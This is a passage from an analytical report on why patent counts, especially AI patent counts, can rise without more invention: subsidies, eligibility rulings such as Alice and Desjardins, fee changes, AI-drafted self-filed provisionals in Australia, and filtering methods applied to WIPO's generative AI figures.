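In *Patent Subsidy and Patent Filing in China* (2012), Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright studied the city of Zhangjiagang, which made its patent subsidies more generous in 2006 while neighbouring cities did not. Applications rose relative to those cities, but each contained fewer claims. Applicants seem to have split inventions into smaller pieces to collect more subsidies. In the four-term breakdown of patent counts, this splitting raises applications per invention and leaves inventions per researcher unchanged.

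In January 2021, China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of June. They could still subsidise granted patents, but only up to half of the official fees. They also had to cut this support by at least a quarter each year and end it by 2025.

CNIPA also cracked down on what it calls abnormal applications. These include repeated filings on essentially the same invention, fabricated data, and inventions clearly beyond the applicant's research capacity. The rules explicitly cover content generated at random with a computer. In 2021, CNIPA flagged 815,000 applications as abnormal, about 16% of all the patent applications it received that year, including those for designs and minor inventions. It flagged them in four batches, and applicants withdrew about 93% of the applications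 in the first three.

The campaign's effect was clearest for utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for minor inventions that CNIPA grants without full examination. Grants fell by a third, from 3.12 million in 2021 to 2.09 million in 2023. Applications for full invention patents fell by about 9% in 2019, during an earlier drive for quality, but they recovered and reached about 1.8 million in 2024. Most counts of AI patents use invention patents, so the crackdown did not cause a comparable drop in those counts.

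Direct subsidies are a poor explanation for China's latest surge. WIPO finds that generative AI patent families from China grew by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, while local governments were supposed to be phasing out their remaining subsidies. Subsidies may have helped build the patent departments and filing habits behind this growth, but more invention and continuing incentives are more likely immediate causes.

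Some of those incentives favour AI in particular. China's plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced its target for all invention patents with a target of raising "high-value" patents from 6.3 to 12 per 10,000 people. A patent can count as high-value if it belongs to a strategic emerging industry, a category that includes AI, or if it has a family member abroad. An official who has to meet the target may therefore prefer an application on "AI-based" crop spraying to one on ordinary crop spraying. Foreign filing, which some analysts treat as a sign of value, can also help to meet the target.

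Most generative AI patent families so far cover only one country. WIPO's count of international families rose by 71% between 2023 and 2025, from 1,931 to 3,297, while the count of all generative AI families rose by about 170%. WIPO attributes the low international share partly to Chinese applicants, who file mostly at home. Recent families may still expand abroad, so the difference in growth will probably shrink as they age.

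A patent can matter even if its owner never files abroad. Fang and colleagues find that universities and state-owned companies play a larger role in AI patenting in China than in the United States. They also find that private Chinese companies are more likely to cite patents from these institutions than patents from other private companies, even though the institutions have had reasons to pursue high patent counts. The finding covers only granted patents, so it excludes applications that CNIPA rejected or pressed applicants to withdraw.

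A Japan Patent Office survey from June 2025 found 239,558 core AI patent families pending in China, 142,386 in force and 59,375 lapsed or withdrawn. The lapsed or withdrawn families made up 13% of the total, compared with 20% in the United States, so these figures don't suggest that Chinese patents are unusually weak. However, 54% of the Chinese families were still pending, compared with 40% of the American ones, and many of those Chinese applications could fail later.

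### Changes in what companies can patent

In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade would fail to pay. Under the two-step test the court applied, a judge or examiner first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, such as a basic financial practice. If it is, the claim must add something inventive, and a generic computer is not enough.

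The *Alice* decision changed the chances of applications that were already pending, although the inventions in them were the same. *Adjusting to Alice*, a USPTO study by Andrew Toole and Nicholas Pairolero (2020), examined 33 technology areas that the decision affected. In the 18 months after the decision, applicants in those areas became 31% more likely to receive an eligibility rejection in the examiner's first response. The USPTO issued more lenient guidance in January 2019, and within a year the likelihood had fallen by 25%.

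If companies file 1,000 AI applications a year and a stricter test lowers the grant rate from 70% to 50%, the number of patents falls from 700 to 500. An analyst who counts only grants would see a 29% decline in AI invention. Applicants can often amend their claims to overcome a rejection, so *Alice* had a smaller effect on grants than on examiners' first responses.

The 2019 guidance could account for part of the steep growth in US AI patent grants from 2018 to 2023 that IFI CLAIMS reports. An analyst could check this by comparing grants with applications by filing year, since the guidance should have raised the grant rate even for applications filed before 2019.

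The USPTO has since moved further in the same direction. In July 2024 it published examples of eligible and ineligible AI claims. In August 2025 it reminded examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if they thought it was more likely than not that the law excluded it. In September 2025, a panel that included the office's new director decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, the DeepMind case on training a model without making it forget earlier tasks. The panel treated the method as an improvement in how the model works and warned against excluding AI inventions too broadly. The office made the decision binding on its examiners and judges in November 2025.

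Applicants had little time to file in response to *Desjardins* before today's data end. A first filing made in November 2025 will normally stay confidential until May 2027. The decision could affect grants sooner, because examiners can apply it to applications filed years ago. A rise in US grants on training methods during 2026 could therefore come from applying a new rule to old inventions, even if research had not changed recently.

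American courts are stricter than the patent office. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit held that companies cannot patent applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data unless they improve the machine learning itself. Japan appears to allow more. JPAA describes an official example in which a server uses machine learning to predict how sweet apples will be when they ship, based on weather and on sensor readings before harvest. Japan's patent office considers the method a patentable kind of invention, but not the sensor data alone. An American court might well reject a claim to the same method, so the same research could lead to a patent application in Japan but not in the United States.

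Rules on challenging patents can also affect how many patents companies seek. Park notes that since 2025 the USPTO has had a separate procedure for declining to review patents that competitors want canceled. If weak patents become harder to challenge, they are worth more in negotiations, and companies have more reason to file for them.

### Fees and deadlines

Higher fees reduce filing, but not by much. *On the Price Elasticity of Demand for Patents* (Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Bruno van Pottelsberghe, 2012) estimates an elasticity of about −0.3, so a 10% fee increase reduces applications by about 3%. In January 2025, the USPTO raised its basic charge for filing, searching and examining an application by about 10%, from $1,820 to $2,000. A 3% drop in applications would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

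The structure of fees can matter more. The USPTO also doubled its charge for each claim beyond the twentieth, from $100 to $200. The ten extra claims in a 30-claim application now cost $2,000, the same as the basic charge for a second application. Before the change, they cost $1,000 and a second application cost $1,820. Companies therefore have more reason to split a long list of claims between two applications, although each resulting patent also brings legal bills and later fees. A fee increase could slightly raise the number of applications per invention.

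Applicants also hurry to beat deadlines. For US applications filed on or after 8 June 1995, Congress changed the life of a patent from 17 years after grant to 20 years after filing. Many applicants rushed to file under the old rule, which could give them longer protection if examination was slow. In monthly data, such a rush appears as a sharp peak before the deadline and a dip after it. In annual data, it can disappear, or be split between two years and mistaken for a trend.

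### What each cause looks like in the data

The table lists the pattern to expect if one of these causes is behind a change in a patent count.

| Cause | Applicants | Place | Timing | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's filing drive | One | Usually its home country only | Sudden, often within months | A few classes, with similar wording |
| Portfolio race | Large rivals, especially those with costly equipment | Countries where they might sue each other | Builds over several years | Complex products such as chips |
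| Subsidies and targets | Thousands, including universities | One country, with little filing abroad | Follows budgets and target dates | Broad, or concentrated in favoured fields |
| Eligibility change | All who use one patent office | One office | Grants change first, then applications | Software, business methods and machine learning |
| Fee change or deadline | All, especially those with many minor inventions | One office | A peak before the date and a dip after it | Nearly every class |

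These causes can overlap. A Chinese software company might file more patent applications in 2026 because its city has a target for high-value patents, its competitors have larger portfolios, and its American lawyers expect *Desjardins* to help. The applications would appear in two countries and several classes, so no single row of the table would describe the increase well.

These surges can also resemble a real increase in invention. If a new AI model made software engineers much more productive, companies might start filing more software patents within months of its release, much as they might after a favourable court decision. Comparing countries would help tell the two apart, because a decision by the USPTO changes the rules only in the United States, while engineers in Germany and South Korea could start using the model in the same week as Americans.

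## Applications written with AI

Comparing countries can separate the effects of a new AI model from those of a subsidy or a court ruling, but it can't show how much of a rise in filings comes from more invention and how much from easier drafting. A model that helps an engineer design a better valve can also help her employer write ten applications for minor valves it once wouldn't have bothered to patent. Both effects have the same cause, begin at about the same time and appear in the same companies, so AI-drafted applications are the hardest kind of filing noise to remove.

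### The falling cost of a draft

A patent attorney usually interviews the inventor, drafts the claims and drawings, and then writes a long description to support them. *Patentformer* (Mudhiganti, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 estimate that this costs more than $10,000 on average for a moderately complex patent. A start-up called Fearn now turns an inventor's notes into a complete application for a flat $2,000, according to Steptoe's *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It*. Fearn at first told inventors to take the draft to their own lawyers, but six weeks later it was also offering to file the application and deal with the examiner.

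Under the rule from earlier, a company should file if (p − 1) × v > c. Suppose a patent adds 5% to an invention's value. If a patent costs $10,000, only inventions worth more than $200,000 justify one. If the cost falls to $2,000 (ignoring official fees), the threshold falls to $40,000. Inventions worth between $40,000 and $200,000 then become worth patenting, even though the number of inventions hasn't changed.

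Some tools automate only part of the drafting. Patentformer, built by Samsung engineers, starts from claims an attorney has written. It matches each part of a claim to the labelled components in the drawings, and a language model trained on about a million examples from computing patents writes the description. In five real uses, the process took 13 minutes on average.

The USPTO allows applicants to use AI to write patent applications. A person must sign the application and make reasonable checks of its contents, but the signature doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

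### Australia's surge in provisional applications

The clearest sign that AI is increasing filing comes from Australia. Provisional applications there rose by 58.1% in 2025, from 4,343 to 6,867, according to *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), a report by IP Australia, the national patent office. An Australian provisional works much like an American one and costs only A$100 to file. Full applications, which Australia calls standard applications, fell by just 0.5%, to 30,348 (Baxter, *Australian IP Report 2026*).

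The share of provisional applicants who filed without a patent attorney rose from 27% to 52% in a year. The share who had never filed for a patent before reached 63%, up from about 42% from 2021 to 2024. IP Australia considers this consistent with AI making it cheaper to search and draft, but it did not measure how many applicants used AI.

These percentages are shares of applicants, not of applications. If the two match, self-filers account for nearly all of the growth:

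| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All provisional applications | 4,343 | 6,867 | 2,524 |
| Self-filers' share | 27% | 52% | |
| Self-filed applications (estimate) | 1,173 | 3,571 | 2,398 |
| All other applications (estimate) | 3,170 | 3,296 | 126 |

By this estimate, self-filers made 2,398 of the 2,524 extra applications, or 95%. Their share of applicants could differ from their share of applications, since a university counts as one applicant even if it files 50 times.

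*Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), a post by patent attorney Mark Summerfield on his blog Patentology, supports the estimate with a direct count. From January to October 2025, self-filers filed 2,563 provisional applications, up from 993 in the same months of 2024, while attorneys filed 2,416, down slightly from 2,456. Self-filers' share of the combined total therefore rose from 29% to 51%, close to the office's figures for applicants. Summerfield found no other year since 1995 in which self-filers had filed more than attorneys.

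He can think of no plausible explanation except generative AI. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because ChatGPT had been available for two years before the jump. If AI is the cause, better models or wider use must have mattered more than the first chatbots did.

Nuwey Pty Ltd, a company registered on 12 December 2025, filed 158 provisional patent applications before the end of the year, or about eight a day, and named the same sole inventor on all of them. This made it Australia's largest filer of provisionals for the year, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026). The largest filer that used an attorney, the University of New South Wales's commercial arm, filed 60. The official fees for Nuwey's 158 applications would total A$15,800.

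But Nuwey accounts for only about 6% of the national increase, and most newcomers filed once or twice. Among the self-filers in the first ten months of 2025, Summerfield found 1,121 individuals who had not appeared on any application since 2010. They filed 1,587 provisionals, an average of 1.4 each. The busiest individuals filed between 22 and 48 each, often on unrelated subjects such as AI, quantum technology and energy.

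The 2025 total is also less unusual over a longer period. Even after the surge, applicants filed over 6% fewer provisional applications than in 2005, according to Mondaq's *IP Australia 2026 Intellectual Property Report*. An analyst with only the annual totals might interpret the 2025 increase as a recovery.

### How many became full applications

By early December 2026, the 12-month deadline for filing a full application has passed for nearly all of the 2025 provisionals. Nuwey's deadlines fall between 12 and 31 December. The number of provisionals followed by full applications should help show how many applicants thought their inventions were worth more money and effort.

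Nobody seems to have published that number. Summerfield said in February 2026 that he would try to work it out, but Patentology had not published a count by early September. The best guide is his 2017 study, in which more than 90% of self-filed provisionals led to no further action. Before the surge, *Chapter 2* (2025) of IP Australia's previous annual report noted that applicants had become more likely over the previous decade to follow a provisional with a full application.

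The flat total for standard applications in 2025 is weak evidence about the surge, because many owners of 2025 provisionals did not have to decide until 2026 whether to file a standard application. Foreign applicants also file more than 90% of Australia's standard applications, and they rarely start with an Australian provisional. If 10% of the 2,398 extra self-filed provisionals led to standard applications, the 240 additional filings would raise the national total by less than 1%, but they would raise the number from Australian residents, which was 2,810 in 2025, by about 9%. The effect would therefore be easier to detect in residents' filings in 2026.

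### Other countries

New Zealand shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Provisional applications rose 79% in 2025, from 416 to 745, while full applications fell 4.4% to 5,538. Summerfield found that filings without an attorney had also increased there, though less than in Australia.

For years, inventors in South Africa filed about 40 to 50 provisional patent applications a month without an attorney. *The Rise Of The DIY Patent* (Davies, 2026) reports 153 in September 2025 and a record 205 in January 2026. Davies works for a patent law firm that would benefit from having these inventors as clients, but his evidence includes the applications' titles, such as "AI-Powered Holistic Bereavement Support and Insurance Claims Integration Platform". Anyone can file a provisional, but South Africa has an unusual safeguard that requires a registered patent attorney to sign the full specification,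 so self-filers can't continue without professional help.

The UK figures are larger and harder to interpret. Patent applications rose by 31.0% in the year to March 2026, from 19,185 to 25,144, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *The Patent Office Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Searches, the next stage, rose by only 7.4%, and requests for examination fell by 1.1%. The office says it is monitoring an increase in AI-assisted filings by people without attorneys.

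A UK applicant can usually wait up to 12 months before requesting a search, so requests may still follow for some of the new applications. Fees also rose by about 25% on average on 1 April 2026, which gave applicants a reason to file early. Trade mark applications rose by 19.6% in the same year. Registering a brand name takes little technical drafting, so cheaper patent drafting cannot explain that increase, and whatever caused it may also have raised patent filings. A breakdown of UK patent applications by whether the applicant had an attorney would help to separate these causes.

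US totals show no comparable surge. USPTO director John Squires told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in the year to September 2025, up 2% (Squires, 2026). Davis (2026), in *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*, reported a 9% fall for calendar year 2025. The different periods are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the 9% fall refers to applications published in 2025, it mostly reflects filing decisions from 2023 and 2024.

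Summerfield suspects that the USPTO is receiving tens of thousands of poor AI-drafted applications. Squires's total grew by only about 9,300, so most of these would have to be provisionals, which his total appears to leave out. Outsiders can't inspect provisionals because the USPTO keeps them confidential, normally even after they lapse. Australia releases basic details such as the title and applicant before publication, which let Summerfield count self-filers within weeks. He calls his view of other offices an educated guess because he lacks similar records for them.

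### Detecting AI text from word frequencies

Analysts could also look for signs of AI drafting in the text of applications. It is hard to prove that a language model wrote a particular document, but easier to estimate how many documents in a large collection contain its writing. Language models overuse certain words, so those words become more common in the collection as models write more of it.

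*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) applied this idea to summaries of medical papers. It compared how often each word appeared with the frequency expected from earlier trends. Hundreds of words became much more common after ChatGPT's release. Most were verbs and adjectives that affect only style, whereas earlier surges had mostly involved nouns for new subjects, such as a disease. The excess implied that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 summaries.

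*Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) uses a simple model to turn a change in word frequency into an estimate of AI use. Observed frequency is a mixture of the frequency in AI-processed text and the frequency that would have occurred without AI. Rearranging gives:

**AI share = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (frequency in AI text − expected frequency)**

Suppose "seamlessly" would normally appear in 2% of patent descriptions, appears in 22% of AI-drafted ones, and now appears in 7% of all new descriptions. The estimated share of new descriptions drafted with AI is (7 − 2) / (22 − 2), or 25%. An analyst who doesn't know the 22% can still say that AI affected at least 5% of the descriptions, because at least that many would not otherwise contain the word.

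The estimate depends heavily on the two numbers that nobody can observe directly. If the word was already spreading and would have reached 4% without AI, the estimated share falls from 25% to 17%. If a newer model uses it in only 12% of drafts, the estimate doubles to 50%. A model's vocabulary also varies with the prompt. Analysts therefore use many words at once and separate style words from words about the subject. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), for example, classifies "enhance" as style and "environmental" as content.

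Another approach estimates the mix of human and AI writing from whole sentences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports the share of sentences that language models had substantially modified in several collections of papers. The method was trained on text from before 2021 and tested on text from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, to check that ordinary changes in writing would not distort its estimates.

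The closest parallel to self-filed patents comes from US courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) checked complaints by people suing without a lawyer for three signs of AI drafting: sentences of similar length, a high density of typical AI words, and a varied vocabulary. It set the threshold for flagging using complaints from before AI was widely available, which gave a normal rate of false alarms to compare later complaints against. The net increase in flagged complaints was 9.8% overall and 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. The study treats this as a measure of visible AI style, not proof that any one person used AI.

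### Why patents are harder

Patents resemble the standard court forms more than the free text. Drafters reuse stock phrases, stick to the same term for each component, and copy whole paragraphs from earlier applications. In *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, Chai, Wang and Wang (2025) found that about 18% of sentences in the documents they examined were template text. The more of a document a drafter copies, the less text remains that could show signs of a language model's writing.

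Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Gap Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Patent Texts*, tested whether those habits also appear in patent text. They gave GPT-3.5 the claims from patents granted between 2019 and 2021 and asked it to write new abstracts, producing 47,058 pairs of original and AI abstracts in English and 67,902 in Chinese. The English AI abstracts were more than twice as long as the originals and contained more verbs and fewer nouns. They were also easier for another language model to predict, a common sign of machine-written text.

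The differences are large enough to suggest that detection could work, but the test was easy. Every AI abstract came from one old model, and no attorney edited the results. A tool like Patentformer, which is trained on real patents and meant to write like them, could avoid many of the words an analyst would look for.

Expected word frequencies are also hard to establish for patents. When one technology booms, more of the documents come from drafters in that field, who have their own habits, and a single large applicant can shift the average. SoftBank's thousands of similar applications could change word frequencies in Japanese business patents even if people had written every one. An analyst would need to compare documents within the same technology and country, and preferably from the same law firm.

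Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of real patent applications that AI drafted. Xiao and colleagues knew of no earlier research on detecting AI-generated patent text. Estimates for scientific papers are a poor substitute, because researchers and patent attorneys have different reasons to use AI and follow different templates. Self-filed provisional applications are the most likely to contain obvious AI text, but patent offices usually don't publish them. Some countries do release their titles, which may be the best available sample.

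Watermarks may eventually make AI-drafted applications easier to detect. In August 2026, Summerfield reported in Patentology that AI companies had begun adding invisible marks to their models' output, which could later prove that a document came from those models. Watermarks can't identify unmarked applications from 2025, and they won't cover every model. A sudden rise in watermarked applications could therefore reflect wider use of watermarks rather than more AI drafting.

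### Are the drafts any good?

Examiners may not eventually remove most of this noise by rejecting poor applications, because some AI drafts seem to be good. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies develop AI, and a preference in a blind test does not show that a patent would survive in court. Still, these lawyers have the expertise to judge a draft and a direct interest in getting good patents.

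Chai and colleagues compared 80 patents written by people with 80 produced by two AI drafting tools. The human drafts mainly had minor errors such as typos. The AI drafts had more structural faults, including descriptions that didn't match the drawings and references to the wrong parts. The researchers work for Patsnap, which sells patent software. Tools other than the two they tested may do better. Patentformer's developers found a similar weakness when an experienced patent writer tested their tool. The writer gave it nearly full marks for legal quality but lower marks for describing figures.

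Summerfield's main concern is people who use AI without knowing what a patent requires. A chatbot can turn a list of components into a plausible claim, but the description also has to explain how to make the invention work. If a self-filer leaves out a necessary detail, she can't add it later and keep her original priority date, so her application might be worthless even if it looks professional. Newer models may ask better questions than those available when Summerfield wrote in December 2025, but an inexperienced applicant still has to recognise a bad answer.

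These views are compatible, because an attorney can correct a draft that a first-time inventor would file unchanged. The good drafts are the bigger problem for analysts. Australia's self-filers stand out because no attorney represents them, but a large company can use AI to write twice as many applications, have its usual attorneys check them, and leave the same patent record as a company whose engineers have become twice as inventive. Summerfield expects large companies to use AI to surround their main inventions with many similar patents, and thinks this could strain patent offices more than self-filers do.

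The number of Australian provisional applications filed through attorneys fell slightly in 2025, so there is little sign so far that AI is leading attorneys' clients to file more. Attorneys there may be using AI to save time or increase their profits without lowering prices enough to increase filings.

### Machine-written prior art

Automatically generated text could also prevent people from getting patents. An invention has to be new compared with everything already public, known as the *prior art*. A published document can count as prior art even if its author never built what it describes. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, a project that used software to recombine text from existing patents and published the results. Most of its output was nonsense, but a modern language model could produce millions of descriptions that make technical sense.

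Suppose somebody publishes a machine-generated list of ten million possible battery electrolytes, and one of them matches the composition that our battery company discovers a year later. The examiner could reject the company's claim because the composition is no longer new. The company could reply that the list doesn't teach anyone how to make the electrolyte, which a document must do to destroy an invention's novelty. But US examiners may presume that a publication does this, so the company would have to produce evidence that the list doesn't.

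In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether a disclosure needs a human author to count as prior art, and whether the volume of AI-generated text should affect how examiners treat it. It is reasonable to worry that such text could block real inventions, but there is no good measure of how often it has. Australia's surge in provisional applications will probably add little to the problem directly, because provisionals that lapse stay unpublished. The risk comes from AI-drafted text that people put online or turn into full applications.

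AI drafting raises the number of patent applications soon after companies adopt it, but machine-written prior art would lower the number of grants a few years later, as examiners found more documents to cite against applications. The number of patents granted could then fall even while engineers were inventing more.

### Inventors who were once priced out

Some of the new applications may describe good inventions by people who could never afford an attorney. In Australia, the number of provisional applications filed by attorneys barely changed, so most of the new filers probably did not switch from attorneys to save money. Summerfield found that several of the busiest new companies had filed coherent sets of applications on subjects such as nutrition and pharmaceuticals. Davies found South African applications for taxi dispatch, water filtration, resealable cans and the management of stokvels,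 which are community savings clubs. Many of these address problems that their inventors probably know well.

Full applications offer weak support for this view. Australian residents filed 2,810 standard applications in 2025, up 9.0% from 2,578, according to IP Australia's *Resident and non-resident filings and locations of origin* (2026). But Summerfield counted 186 more self-filed standard applications in the first ten months of the year, so self-filing could account for much of that increase too. In his 2017 study, nearly 80% of self-filed standard applications had produced nothing of value.

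Even if every new application describes a real invention, people may not be inventing more. Suppose a plumber thought of a better valve in 2019 and filed in 2025, once a chatbot could write the application. She raised the share of inventions that are filed. Had the chatbot helped her think of the valve, she would also have raised the number of inventions. Summerfield doesn't know which case is more common among people who file for themselves. A patent office could find out by asking a few hundred of them when they had the idea, what AI contributed, and whether they would have filed without it.

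## Telling more invention from more filing

Patent offices rarely ask applicants when they had an idea or what AI contributed to it, so an analyst has to work out from the records whether invention has grown or only filing has. Economists had the same problem when the number of patents granted to US inventors more than doubled between the mid-1980s and 1998.

### The American patent surge

From 1900 to 1980, US inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 applications a year, according to NBER's summary of *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998). By 1995 they were filing about 120,000. Most people attributed the increase to the specialist patent appeals court that Congress created in 1982. Before 1980, appeals courts upheld 62% of rulings that someone had infringed a valid patent, and between 1982 and 1990 they upheld 90%.

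Kortum and Lerner (1997; published 1998), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this explanation against its rivals. Jaffe (1999), in *The U.S. Patent System in Transition*, describes four explanations that they considered:

- *Friendly court*: patents became more valuable, so companies filed on more of their inventions.
- *Regulatory capture*: large companies had obtained rules that suited them and were now exploiting them.
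- *Fertile technology*: biotechnology and computing had opened up more things to invent.
- *Productive research*: better management and computers let researchers invent more for the same effort.

A friendly court or regulatory capture would lead to more filing, while fertile technology or more productive research would lead to more invention. Each explanation also predicts a different pattern across countries, fields or companies.

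| Explanation | Expected pattern | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly court | Foreigners also file more in the US, and Americans have no new reason to file abroad | Foreign filing in the US did not speed up, and Americans filed more abroad |
| Regulatory capture | Large, established patent owners account for the growth | New companies and companies with few earlier patents gained share |
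| Fertile technology | Growth is concentrated in a few new fields | Patenting sped up in about 70% of patent classes |
| Productive research | Growth is broad, at home and abroad | Consistent with all of the above |

The study cleverly compares countries to test whether the new court caused the rise in patenting. If the court had made US patents more valuable, German companies should have wanted more of them too, while American companies would have had no new reason to file in Germany. Instead, the United States became a much bigger source of patent applications but not a more attractive place to file them.

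Kortum and Lerner also checked what share of applications succeeded. If companies had started to file on marginal ideas, examiners should have rejected a larger share, but the success rate of US inventors did not fall. The remaining explanation was that research had become more productive, which they attributed mainly to better management and a shift towards applied work.

They reached this conclusion by elimination, without measuring research productivity directly, and the timing fits it poorly. US research spending began to climb in the late 1970s, about a decade before patenting did. Studies of individual companies find almost no delay between a change in research spending and a change in patent applications, so if research had become more productive in the 1970s, patents should have followed within a few years.

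### Sorting the same patents by company

Hall (2004), in *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, found a pattern that points towards more filing rather than more invention. Growth in US patent applications jumped in 1984, from an average of 0.3% a year to 6.9%. Hall sorted American inventors' applications by technology and by the industry of the company that owned them. Applications grew in every broad field of technology, as Kortum and Lerner had found. But companies in electronics, computing and scientific instruments accounted for essentially all of the growth among US companies.

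These companies had also increased their filings in chemistry and mechanical engineering, which made the surge look broader than it was. If research in general had become more productive, chemical and drug companies should also have filed more, but Hall found little sign of a break in the trend for chemical or drug patents. She thinks the more likely cause is a change of strategy among electronics companies, which fits the portfolio race among chipmakers.

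Electronics companies might also have become more inventive, perhaps because they were the first to use computers heavily in their own research. *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation* (Cook 2007) finds that the friendlier court and more productive research both contributed to the growth in patent lawsuits, but this does not show how much either contributed to the growth in patents. Economists have complete data on the surge in patents, which began more than 40 years ago, but still have not fully explained it. An analyst of AI can still use Hall's method of sorting patents by owner, because it takes little extra work and can reverse the conclusion.

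### Why these tests work less well on AI

Kortum and Lerner's tests work best when the suspected cause of extra filing is confined to one country, such as a court or a subsidy. But a language model that drafts patent applications is available in many countries and can describe inventions in many fields. It also helps small companies and first-time applicants most, because they were least able to afford attorneys.

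Cheaper drafting would therefore increase filings at home and abroad, in most fields, with newcomers gaining share. Kortum and Lerner took this same pattern as a sign of more productive research. The success rate of applications might still distinguish more invention from more filing, but only if AI drafts are worse than human ones or describe weaker ideas.

Analysts need other methods for AI. The simplest is to filter out the applications least likely to reflect real invention and measure how much growth remains. Comparing fields is a stronger method because it can also help identify the cause of the growth.

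### Filters, from weakest to strongest

The crudest filter removes the largest new filers. An analyst should set the rule before looking at the results, such as excluding any applicant that accounts for more than 5% of this year's filings and has increased its own filings at least tenfold in two years. The rule works only if no company becomes ten times as inventive that quickly. That is a safe assumption for most companies today, but if AI ever automates invention, a start-up with an automated laboratory might be the first applicant the rule excludes. The filter also misses surges from many small applicants, like the one in Australian provisionals.

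A *fixed panel* excludes newcomers by following only established applicants, such as companies that filed in every year from 2015 to 2019. It assumes that these companies' filing habits haven't changed. It would have failed badly in the 1980s, because it would have kept the established chipmakers that were competing to build patent portfolios quickly and dropped the new companies whose growing share was part of Kortum and Lerner's evidence for more invention.

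Where applicants begin with a provisional application, an analyst can exclude those that never lead to a full one. Suppose provisionals rise from 1,000 to 1,600 while the share that applicants follow up falls from 60% to 40%. Full applications then rise from 600 to 640, an increase of 7%, compared with 60% for provisionals. This filter works only if a full application is expensive enough to make applicants reconsider. It gets weaker as AI makes full applications cheap to draft, and outsiders can't apply it to confidential US provisionals.

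Grants reflect the judgement of examiners, and renewals reflect that of owners. The simplest measure multiplies applications by the share that examiners approve. This assumes that examiners apply the same standard every year, but court decisions such as *Alice* can change it. Comparing software with other fields in the same patent office helps. If the success rate for software applications falls from 70% to 60% while the rate for everything else stays at 70%, either software applicants are filing on weaker ideas or the rules for software have changed. The analyst can then check the reasons for rejection, since a change in eligibility law should not produce more rejections for lack of novelty. Renewals are harder to inflate because owners must pay for them, but they come years after the grant.

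International patent families are probably the best of these filters. An applicant who files in a second country has to pay for local lawyers and often for translation, and few will do so for an idea they expect to abandon. De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (2009), in *A policy insight into the R&D-patent relationship*, tested this by comparing patents per researcher across countries. They found that domestic first filings mostly reflect differences in the propensity to patent, while international filings, especially *triadic* ones covering the United States, Europe and Japan, better reflect differences in research productivity.

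The filter is less reliable for following one country over time. *On the Origins of the Worldwide Surge in Patenting* (Danguy, de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2013) studied 18 industries in 19 countries from 1987 to 2005. First filings per unit of research spending stayed roughly constant, while filings at the large US and European offices rose. The paper concludes that filings rose because companies were seeking protection in more places, not because research had become more productive. *Exploring the Worldwide Patent Surge*, a WIPO working paper, also finds that repeat filings of the same invention, mostly in additional countries, contributed considerably to the worldwide growth in filings.

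Counting families instead of applications removes those repeat filings. But a family that would once have been filed only in Germany still enters the international count when its owner also files in the United States. If AI translation makes foreign filing much cheaper, the number of international families could rise with no change in invention.

### WIPO's generative AI figures after filtering

The table applies two of these filters to WIPO's published figures on generative AI. It removes SoftBank, the largest new filer, and then counts only international families.

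| Generative AI patent families | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, all | 398 | 3,835 | 9.6-fold |
| Japan, without SoftBank | about 398 | about 850 | 2.1-fold |
| World, all | about 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7-fold |
| World, without SoftBank | about 14,000 | about 34,800 | 2.5-fold |
| World, international families only | 1,931 | 3,297 | 1.7-fold |

The calculation for Japan subtracts all 2,985 of SoftBank's patent families from the 2025 figure, because the company published nearly all of them that year. It also assumes that their inventors were in Japan. Japan has by far the fastest growth of the leading countries when SoftBank is included, but without SoftBank its growth is slower than China's (2.7-fold) and Germany's (3.4-fold), though still faster than South Korea's (1.5-fold).

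The United States needs the same check of removing its top filer. US families rose 3.7-fold, from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company and the largest American owner, published 640 families in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if all 640 came from US inventors in 2025 and Alphabet had none in the 2023 count, families from the rest of the country would still have grown about 3.2-fold, so no single company explains the increase.

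The international filter has a larger effect on the world total. International families account for about 6% of the families added between 2023 and 2025. Single-country families grew 2.9-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for international ones.

Part of this difference arises because the 2025 families are newer. WIPO's data date from March 2026, so a family first published in December 2025 had about three months to appear in a second country, while one from 2023 had more than two years. About 14% of the 2023 families are international so far, compared with 9% of the 2025 families. If the 2025 share also reaches 14%, international families will have grown 2.7-fold, the same as the total. Their growth could therefore be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold, or higher if the share passes 14%. A fairer comparison would count each year's families at the same age, for example by ignoring any foreign publication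 more than three months after the end of that year.

### What a clean count of AI patents leaves out

Generative AI patenting still seems to have grown a good deal after filters remove applications that look weak. This growth helps show how much companies are investing in generative AI and trying to protect. It does not show how many inventions they made with AI, because the filtered count still covers applications about generative AI, whether or not AI helped make the inventions.

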